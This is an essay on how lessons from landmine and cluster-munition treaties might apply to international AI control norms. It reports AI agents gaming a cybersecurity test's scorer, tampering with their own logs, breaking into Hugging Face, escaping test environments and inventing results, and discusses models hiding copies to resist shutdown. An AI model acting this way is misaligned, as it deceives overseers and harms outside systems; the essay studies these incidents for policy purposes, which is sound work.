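The governments behind the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration have not opened a negotiation, defined a serious incident or arranged regular reports. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions did the equivalent of all three, and also pressured manufacturers and gathered evidence that armies could not easily dismiss. Each of these methods has a counterpart in AI, although some need much more cooperation from the leading developers than others.

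### Leaving a blocked forum

Moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) worked for mines and cluster munitions because in each case a government offered to host new talks, set a date and let willing states decide. Some of those states owned the weapons, so the bans changed their behavior.

Supporters of a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, have not managed this. The dispute is the closest parallel to frontier AI because it also concerns human control over software that powerful states want to keep developing.

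CCW members have discussed the subject for more than a decade. In 2023 treaty supporters also took it to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its disarmament committee votes first and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. Support has been overwhelming:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
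| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons did little more than stress that the problem was urgent, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that another resolution won 163 votes in October 2026.

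Support among the leading states for UN resolutions on killer robots has fallen. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States neither voted against nor abstained that year. In 2025 it voted against, and China abstained again, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

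Supporters tried to move part of the process to another forum. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and 96 states attended in May 2025. But the next resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and sent the drafting work back to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) calls this extremely disappointing, since 42 states had announced in September that they were ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

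The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank over the rest of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the account is detailed and matches news reports on the outcome.

A clear majority at first backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the draft. Supporters then kept making concessions until the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said that states would negotiate prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions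 and restrictions", and by 3:30 the other delegations had given up both terms.

States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The consensus requirement means any of the 128 members can still block the result (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

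They probably have enough partners to do so. The 42 states that were ready to negotiate in 2025 are nearly as many as the 46 that began the cluster munitions process in Oslo. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and four of the seven had helped Norway lead the Oslo talks. They still needed a government willing to invite the others to a capital on a fixed date. It is harder to say how many of the 164 states would accept, because the resolution they voted for required very little of them.

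Formal negotiations on frontier AI have not begun, so their organisers could still avoid the CCW's problem. They would need to settle the voting rule before discussing the substance, and let the agreement enter into force once enough states join, whichever states they are. The agreement would not have to be a treaty. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a Canadian study of earlier disarmament campaigns, describes how Ireland offered to host talks on a political declaration after the CCW failed in 2016 to deal with the bombing of towns and cities.

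Such an agreement would bind none of the frontier AI companies if the United States and China did not join. This is a serious objection to a control treaty but a weaker one to a transparency agreement, because governments can report what happens on their own territory. Australia did not need American consent to disclose the Medicare break-in once it knew about it. Twenty governments could agree to disclose every serious AI incident on their public networks within 30 days, and no developer could veto the reports.

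States may also resist a text that others wrote even if they accept the principle behind it. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems. The United States voted against the resolution, although its president and China's had endorsed the same principle a year earlier. France and Britain, which later supported the Paris Declaration, also voted against it. A smaller group that involves such states from the first draft may achieve more than a large majority that presents them with a finished text.

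### Defining what is forbidden

The ban on cluster munitions was easier to apply because an inspector could count and weigh the submunitions, whereas AI has no comparable object to measure. Project Ploughshares calls new military technologies "omni-use" because the same software can serve an army, a hospital and a bank, and it finds that the idea of a weapon becomes elusive. A rule for frontier AI can avoid part of this problem by defining what a developer must or must not do.

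The largest attempt to get governments to agree on such rules is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A red line is an internationally agreed ban on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed the campaign at its launch on 22 September 2025, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026, its supporters included more than 300 people and 90 organisations, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

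The campaign asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It suggested starting by then with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching talks on a binding treaty. The Call for Control is closer to the second, but its signatories did not launch talks or list any prohibitions. With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

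The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any of them, and leaves the exact wording to scientists and diplomats. This made it easier to sign but postponed the hardest question, whether an outsider could tell if a developer had complied. Two of the campaign's examples concern loss of control. Legislators already use a third kind of line, a limit on computing power.

**A computing threshold.** An outsider can use the size of a data centre to estimate how many operations a training run took. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, at a site with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second. At full capacity, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

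Chips do not reach full capacity in training, however, and the company may use part of the site for something else. If the outsider believes that the chips ran at 20% to 50% of capacity and that training the model used between a quarter and all of the site, the estimate runs from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. That whole range is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the model is over California's threshold of 10^26, though the company could find out from its own records in minutes.

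The bigger weakness is that the number of computing operations is a poor measure of danger. As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less computing, so a fixed threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some next year. A threshold therefore works better as a test for who must report and admit evaluators than as a prohibition.

**A ban on self-replication.** The campaign's example covers "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It is unclear whether the offence is being able to do this or actually doing it. Evaluators can test the ability to replicate by placing a model in a closed network with a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and access to some servers, then watching whether it gets a second copy running. The test can reveal a breach by showing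 that the model has the ability, but it cannot establish compliance, because when a model fails, the evaluators may have given it poor tools or it may have held back.

A ban on autonomous replication itself is easier to understand than a ban on the ability to do it, but outsiders might learn of a breach only after a copy had escaped. Developers accused of a breach could also point out that they authorise the copying of their models every day and use them to help build new ones. A ban on the ability could soon apply to most leading models. The campaign cites an expert forecast, from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, that autonomous replication would most likely arrive in 2027.

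A narrower rule would be easier to check. It could forbid developers from giving any model both its own weights and the means to obtain outside computers, unless a named person approved this for a particular test. An evaluator could then inspect the model's permissions instead of guessing at its abilities. The rule would also cover mistakes like the one that left Anthropic's test environment online.

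**A duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism.** The campaign would seek to prohibit developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate once people lose meaningful control of them. This "termination principle" comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 statement by experts and civil-society groups. Evaluators could test compliance with an unannounced drill. They would order the developer to stop a model everywhere, time the response and compare the developer's list of servers with records from its cloud providers. If the rule allowed 15 minutes and copies at one contractor ran for three hours, the developer would be in breach.

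A drill shows that staff can stop a model that does nothing to prevent it, but not that they could stop one that had hidden copies of itself or persuaded an employee to wait. The duty would also create a conflict over open-weight models, which nobody can recall after the public has downloaded them. A strict version would ban their release above some level of capability, and Chinese developers and France's Mistral would have reason to object.

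Even so, the shutdown duty is the best of the three as a control norm. It is clear what counts as a breach, evaluators can repeat the test every few months, and a developer would struggle to explain a refusal. A computing threshold could determine which companies must hold the drills.

However, a good definition does not guarantee a rule. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons. But eleven weeks later, they could not agree to negotiate about the weapons.

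### Reporting on a fixed date

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of joining and again by 30 April every year. All members answer the same questions. A state that declared a million mines last year and 700,000 this year has to account for the other 300,000, and independent researchers can compare its answers with what they find on the ground. Some members file late or not at all, but others can see when a report is late or missing.

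Most of the questions have an equivalent for frontier AI:

| Mine report | Possible AI report |
|---|---|
| Types and numbers of mines in stock | Models in training, in internal use or on sale above a computing threshold |
| Technical features of each type | Evaluation results, with the test method and the evaluator's name |
| Mines kept for training | Models kept without safeguards for research |
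| Location of minefields | Serious incidents and the outside systems they affected |
| Mines destroyed during the year | Models withdrawn or restricted, with reasons |
| Steps taken to warn civilians | Dates on which the developer told affected owners and governments |

The last row would have been useful in the Medicare case, which OpenAI reported weeks late. An annual report is too slow to serve as a warning, so companies would also need a short deadline for reporting each incident. The annual report is useful because it lets outsiders compare companies and years.

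Guterres has asked for openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In a near miss, a model might obtain a stolen password but be stopped by a firewall before using it. Near misses are more common than serious incidents, so they can reveal a pattern before anyone is harmed. They are also easier to hide, because there is no victim to complain.

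Regular reports can make a developer look worse for testing thoroughly and reporting honestly. A developer that looks hard for bad behaviour will find more of it than one that barely looks, and newspapers will rank the two by the number of incidents they admit to. The reports should therefore include how much testing each company did. If one company reports 20 incidents in 1,000 test runs and another reports four in 100, the first has five times as many incidents but half the rate. The rate also depends on how difficult the tests were, so at least some tests need to be the same for every company.

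Developers will also argue, sometimes rightly, that details of a security flaw would help attackers or competitors. Governments could accept those details in a confidential annex but require the public version to give the date, the type of incident and the affected country, so that a company could not withhold everything by classifying it as sensitive.

Article 7 binds only states that joined the treaty, and an AI agreement without the leading states would likewise bind only its members. Members could still ask developers to file reports voluntarily and publish a list of those that did not. They could also collect reports from hospitals, ministries and companies in member states about what AI agents did to their systems. If a developer's report omits an incident that a member has published, anyone can see the omission. This check misses whatever happens entirely inside the developer's network,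 including much of what would matter most for loss of control.

### Commitments by companies

Campaigners against cluster munitions faced manufacturers in more than thirty countries, and many of those manufacturers sold mainly to their own governments. A handful of companies build nearly all frontier models, and they sell to the public in most of the world. They also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, some of whom have strong views about safety.

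Some of these companies will make promises that their government will not. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the shutdown clause in the Paris Declaration.

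Leading developers had already made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where they pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a safety framework with such thresholds. OpenAI's framework, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines quotes, requires the company to "halt further development" of a model with critical cyber-attack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

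On paper, this is stricter than anything in the Call for Control. But OpenAI defines the critical level, runs or commissions the tests, decides which safeguards are adequate and can rewrite the framework. Its rivals use different definitions, so the public cannot easily tell which company is the most cautious. Voluntary thresholds are much more useful as a first draft of a common rule than as a substitute for one.

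The best evidence that a company may keep a promise under pressure is a dispute from early 2026. The US Department of War wanted Anthropic to drop two limits from a $200 million contract, one against mass surveillance inside the United States and the other against fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines recounts. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Because the limits were specific, everyone could see whether Anthropic gave way. It held out even though the department had threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk. In late February the department made that designation, and the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

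That dispute, however, was about how a customer may use a model, not whether the company may build a stronger one. To keep a promise to stop training, a developer might have to let its rivals take the lead for months. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris text on outside evaluation adds to the problem, because it lets each company decide what the promise requires, so a company can hardly break it.

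Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves. One answer is a conditional promise, which takes effect only when enough rivals have made it too. For example, a pledge to hold quarterly shutdown drills could begin once any four of six named developers had signed. Requiring all six would let any one of them block the pledge, as India could with the nuclear test ban. A conditional promise makes a small precaution such as a drill more likely, but it probably would not be enough for a pause in training, because the two companies outside the agreement would gain a great deal by continuing.

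The rivals would also have to include Chinese developers. Z.ai's support for the red lines campaign suggests that they could be persuaded, though signing an appeal to governments is much easier than accepting limits on one's own models.

Lagging states can help by asking every developer for the same specific, dated commitment. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration, and a foreign minister can ask them why as easily as a campaigner can. Such requests may produce more disclosure and make dishonesty more embarrassing. But unless a law or a large customer backs them, they are unlikely to stop a company from training a model it thinks it needs.

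### Evidence from expert bodies

Expert evidence helped the weapons campaigns because outsiders could collect it. Red Cross surgeons saw landmine injuries firsthand, and survey teams in Lebanon counted unexploded M85 bomblets without asking the manufacturer or the Israeli army.

In most of these cases, the harm came before the norm. Project Ploughshares found that states have rarely banned a weapon before anyone used it in war. The main exception is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Supporters of a norm on loss of control want to act before a catastrophe, so they have to persuade governments with evidence from tests and near misses, whereas casualties helped make the case against mines. Governments need experts they all trust to interpret that evidence.

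The *International AI Safety Report* is the most developed attempt to give governments a common account of what is known and disputed. It reviews published research and does not test models. A common account makes it harder for a delegation to dismiss the subject as science fiction. The report's weakness is that it is slow. The 2026 edition came out in February, five months before the disclosures that made the subject urgent.

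The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers some of the same topics, but the General Assembly created it in 2025, so states that had no part in the earlier summits have a better claim to its attention. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Their mandate excludes military uses. The red lines campaign has suggested that the panel publish a brief on which prohibitions are technically clear and verifiable. Such a brief would be useful because diplomats could then debate whether to accept a shutdown duty instead of whether anyone could verify compliance.

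Of the three mechanisms, only government evaluation institutes can produce new evidence about a model before its release. Several countries have one, and they belong to an international network that includes the United States and Kenya but not China. The institutes can develop shared tests, repeat one another's work and train evaluators for states that have no institute. A developer would find it harder to attribute a result to one government's politics if British, Japanese and Kenyan evaluators had all obtained it.

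Most lagging states cannot yet take part on equal terms. Macron told the UN in September that countries must be able to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Participants in an AI safety summit in Barbados in November proposed regional pools of the chips needed for testing, funded by governments, businesses and philanthropies. A shared pool would let smaller countries check released models themselves, but would not give them access to unreleased ones.

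The comparison with Lebanon is weakest on access. The M85 left evidence in fields and gardens, whereas a developer keeps its most capable models on its own servers and can choose who tests them, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. It can also withdraw access after an unwelcome report. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for independent verification alongside common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026), but no international body has the right to carry out that verification.

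Experts can still gather some evidence without that right. Anyone can run an open-weight model, and any customer can test a product on sale, within the developer's terms. When agents break into outside systems, they leave traces that the owners of those systems can examine. Evidence from these sources could show that a developer's public claims were wrong, which would put pressure on it to let evaluators see more. But it would reveal little about a model that the developer used only internally.

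### Transparency first, control later

All five mechanisms can support transparency norms. Lagging states can begin with regular reporting and shared evidence, because they already control information about what AI agents do on their networks and how released models behave in tests. Those two mechanisms do not by themselves support control norms. An institute can find that a company is unable to stop its model, and a report can make this public, but neither obliges the company to act.

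Changing forums can also let willing states negotiate a duty to keep models under human control, exact definitions can make a breach recognisable, and company commitments can let a developer accept the duty before its government does. But all three depend on the first two mechanisms discussed above, because a promise to keep a working off-switch is worth little if no outsider is allowed to watch the developer use it.

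The shutdown drill is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of norm. A developer could accept it without pausing research or giving up a product, and evaluators could publish how long the shutdown took without revealing how the model works. If a company signed the Paris Declaration but refused to let anyone observe a drill, governments would have good reason to doubt that its "fail-safe mechanisms" worked.

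## Mechanisms that fail to carry over to AI

A shutdown drill would cost a developer a few hours of work. A binding limit on which models it may train could cost it its lead over competitors, and lagging states have a much weaker chance of making such a limit effective. The sceptical argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bans that states made without the leading powers changed outsiders' conduct mainly where compliance was cheap.
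2. A binding control norm would cost the leading states a great deal.
3. Breaches would happen inside laboratories, where outsiders cannot see them.
4. Lagging states therefore cannot make such a norm effective alone.

The conclusion applies only to binding control norms, so a sceptic can accept it and still support incident reporting. It is also limited to lagging states acting alone, since the norm might work if a leading state or its developers wanted it too.

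### Did outsiders comply only when it was cheap?

The weapons treaties mostly support this claim. The United States barely used mines or cluster munitions in wars where it had little need of them, but it sent both to Ukraine when Ukraine needed them. France and Britain gave up cluster munitions they had wanted to keep, but they joined the treaty, so their example is little evidence of how states outside it behave.

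Complying can become easier, however, as armies find substitutes. The equivalent for AI would be a dependable way to control a very capable model, because a developer that had one could accept a strict norm and continue building.

No such method exists yet. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Until the methods improve, the only sure way for a developer to comply with a strict control norm is not to build superintelligence, which is also the most expensive option.

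### What restraint would cost the leading states

According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), halting frontier development would require governments to ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that lets developers achieve more with less computing. Each state would also have to let its rivals verify its compliance, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

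Neither leading state is close to accepting such terms. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 study by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate the companies at home. It also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

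Loss of control would also harm the state whose developer caused it. A landmine laid in Cambodia endangered nobody in the country that made it, whereas an AI system that its developer could not stop might do its first damage in the developer's own country.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this point to argue against the United States racing China to superintelligence. The case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. A system able to defeat any rival's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that country's survival. Such an advantage would also require the system to improve extremely quickly, which in theory is when people are most likely to lose control. A rival that saw the advantage coming might also attack the data centres before the system was ready.

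If governments believe this, Katzke and Futerman argue, they face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Some invented payoffs show the difference:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **We race** | 2 | 1 |

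Suppose the government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, and racing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so it should hold back. At 40%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so it should race. The two options are equally good at 50%.

Now suppose the government thinks it could easily control whatever it builds and values winning alone at 4 instead of 2. If it sees a 60% chance that its rival will hold back, racing is worth 2.8 and holding back is still worth 1.8. Racing remains better even if the government is certain that its rival will hold back, so inspections would not help.

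A leading state will therefore see little disadvantage in restraint only if it believes that loss of control is a serious danger and that its rival will probably hold back too. Lagging states can contribute to the first belief through shared evidence and expert bodies. They can do much less about the second, because it depends on inspections that only the United States and China can permit.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also has limits. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and argue only that advocates of a race should worry about it. A government that expects steady economic gains from AI, and no sudden military breakthrough, can reject their starting assumption. They were also optimistic about verification, partly because they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation looks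 doubtful in late 2026, when the companies closest to automating AI research also sell their models to the public.

Some of the people who would lose from restraint have asked for it. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Earlier that month, experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a meeting of Nobel laureates at the Vatican, where participants called for measures to prevent AI from improving itself fully automatically unless people can monitor and halt it.

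These appeals weaken the claim that the industry sees a control norm only as a loss, but a developer can sincerely want a rule that binds all its competitors and still refuse to limit itself first. The July signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, but they did not ask it to impose a limit. Nor did they address the governments that later signed the Call for Control.

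How much states would have to give up also depends on which control norm is proposed. The sceptic is right about a cap on training as long as the leading states distrust each other or think the danger is small.

### What outsiders can see

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best test of whether laboratories can hide a breach. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

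Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI, the developer, which a sceptic would not have expected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had called in the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened, and that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

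But Hugging Face saw only the end of a series of events that began in May inside OpenAI's test systems. The agents had turned a file-sharing system into a message board, and about 1,200 of them used it to send 70,000 messages. About 700 later took part in the attack. No outsider could have known about the message board before the agents reached somebody else's servers.

Outside evaluators later learned much more. OpenAI invited the research organisation Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, to investigate. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three of their researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

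The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers to the cybersecurity test and broke in to learn how its automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Most people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The agents had also made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A developer's records might therefore mislead an inspector even if the developer was honest.

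OpenAI decided what the investigators would study and limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report also left out the instructions its staff had given the agents. METR now wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents routinely. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A lagging state cannot order a foreign company to allow this.

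Evaluators can also find problems that never harm anyone outside the company. In May 2026, METR published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks. All four companies had agreed to take part, and no Chinese developer participated.

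Employees are another possible source, as with the OpenAI staff's warnings about weak monitoring, but a government cannot plan on leaks.

Outsiders can therefore detect more than sceptics claim, but mainly when a system escapes or a company cooperates. The most important breaches of a binding control norm might involve neither. A developer could train a forbidden model and use it for research on its own servers, leaving outsiders no damaged system to examine.

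Outsiders are somewhat more likely to detect the training of a frontier model than its use. Barnett notes that such a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that promised to destroy a dangerous model could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a suspicious government. A state that gives up its mines can blow them up in front of witnesses, although it too could keep some back.

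The sceptical conclusion therefore holds for a strict limit on training or internal use, at least while both leading states oppose one, but it is much weaker for a modest duty such as the shutdown drill.

### No frontier models to give up

Several of the states that campaigned against mines and cluster munitions owned these weapons. By destroying their stocks, they showed other armies that it was possible to manage without them. They also protected themselves against the charge of asking only others to make sacrifices.

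Lagging states have no frontier models to renounce. If Norway promised never to train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations, no developer would have to change its plans, and no government would learn what a state gives up by holding back. Wilkinson and colleagues report that European policymakers already face criticism for over-regulating AI without having "skin in the game".

A state such as South Korea or France could instead announce that it would not try to build a frontier model until independent evaluators were satisfied that people could control it. This would be a sacrifice, because both countries have developers that might one day catch up. However, many middle powers are basing their plans for economic growth on AI, and worry about losing access to the technology has already made them less willing to adopt strict rules. They are unlikely to abandon a domestic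 industry in the hope that companies in California will follow their example.

Governments could more easily restrict their own use of AI. A finance ministry could refuse to let AI agents make payments that staff cannot reverse, and practice working without AI for one day each year. It would lose some efficiency and have to keep people trained for the work. Such a policy would address the passive kind of loss of control and make the government's concern more believable. But it could not show that a company can stay in business after shelving its best model, which is what developers most need to know.

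Only a developer could show that a company can hold back a model for safety reasons and keep its customers. If a leading American or Chinese company did so, its competitors would have an example like that of an army that scrapped its mines. Lagging states could not make that decision themselves, though they could praise it or reward it with contracts.

### Victims and the case for waiting for a crisis

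Landmine survivors could tell diplomats what the weapon had done to them. So far, the best-documented victims of runaway AI agents are organisations, such as Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare and the owners of several American government websites. The Call cites such incidents, but the text Finland's president published mentions no one who was hurt.

The closest AI has come to victim testimony is the briefing that Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, gave the UN Security Council in September. But a technology executive describing a security breach does not arouse the same feelings as a child who has lost a leg. Delangue's company also depends on a thriving AI industry, so it aims to make AI development safer and has little reason to stigmatise the technology.

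People have been hurt by AI in other ways, such as through fraud. A campaign could use their testimony to support rules on AI in general, but the testimony would be weak evidence for a norm on loss of control, because the systems involved did what somebody told them to do.

In March 2026, before most of the year's disclosures, Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction untenable. In their account, a highly visible disaster focuses attention, gives leaders temporary authority to act and makes it harder for any one party to block an agreement. The opportunity ends when attention shifts or the affected industries regroup.

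The study's examples show how much responses to crises can vary. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks. After the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. The Covid-19 pandemic did far more harm than WannaCry, but the response was disjointed. The study attributes the differences to how people framed the event, who had legitimate authority, whether institutions already existed and whether the main actors' interests aligned.

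Events since March support part of this view. The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents helped produce the Call, the White House commitment and the Paris Declaration within four months. Governments evidently do not need mass casualties to make statements. But none of the three created a binding international obligation, so those incidents may have been too small to overcome the resistance the study describes.

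A larger crisis might not help lagging states either. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in the United States, Washington might well respond by imposing sanctions and speeding up its own AI programme. Governments could also disagree for months about the cause, because the developer would hold most of the evidence. After Chernobyl, by contrast, other countries could measure the fallout themselves.

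Relying on a crisis is also riskier for loss of control than for banking, because people may not be able to recover from a severe case. An outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, and further incidents have followed, including those Anthropic disclosed in October. Still, a more capable system might hide its preparations better and attempt something its developer could not undo.

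Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis by drafting treaty frameworks, agreeing on red lines and giving their AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency. Lagging states can do much of this without American or Chinese consent. A crisis might then create the political will that testimony created for mines, and governments could make better use of it if they already had a finished text.

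### Would a treaty arrive in time?

The earlier treaties give a rough idea of how long a binding agreement might take. The table counts from the moment when governments committed themselves to negotiating, or when one government publicly set a deadline for a treaty:

| Treaty | Launch | Text adopted | In force | Launch to entry into force | Same pace from 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
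| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 29 months | February 2029 |
| Cluster Munitions Convention | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | 41 months | February 2030 |
| Nuclear Ban Treaty | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 49 months | October 2030 |

These dates are optimistic because the Call did not launch a negotiation. It more closely resembles Austria's promise in Vienna in December 2014 to fill the legal gap on nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Ban Treaty took effect about 73 months later, and the same interval would delay an AI treaty until October 2032.

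In the three earlier negotiations, diplomats wrote the treaties much faster than states ratified them. At the same drafting pace, they could adopt an AI treaty between April and December 2027. A treaty can also influence states outside it before it enters into force, as when the United States changed its position on cluster munitions a few months after the Oslo talks began. But members would usually have no legal duty to comply until the treaty entered into force.

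Forecasters disagree about whether 2029 would be too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, they all expected that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. If either forecast is right, even a treaty that moved as fast as the landmine ban could easily come too late.

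In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such AI before 2029 at more than 50%. A treaty that moved at the Mine Ban Treaty's pace would take effect in February 2029, almost exactly the cut-off both used. The chance that it would take effect before such AI arrives is therefore about 80% on Erdil's estimate and below 50% on Kokotajlo's.

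Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI could speed up its own development without many more chips or much new data. If it could, better models would find more efficient methods, which would produce better models still, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify high confidence. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times, so a much slower path remains possible.

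The forecasters' past results do not settle the matter. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project had also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated programming to superintelligence, which they had set in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other factors. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence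 by 2030, within the range of the treaty dates.

The usual treaty timetable is risky on any of these forecasts. Even Erdil's 20% is a high probability for something that could make the agreement obsolete before it took effect. If Erdil is right, an early agreement would still be useful because states would have more than ten years to improve it.

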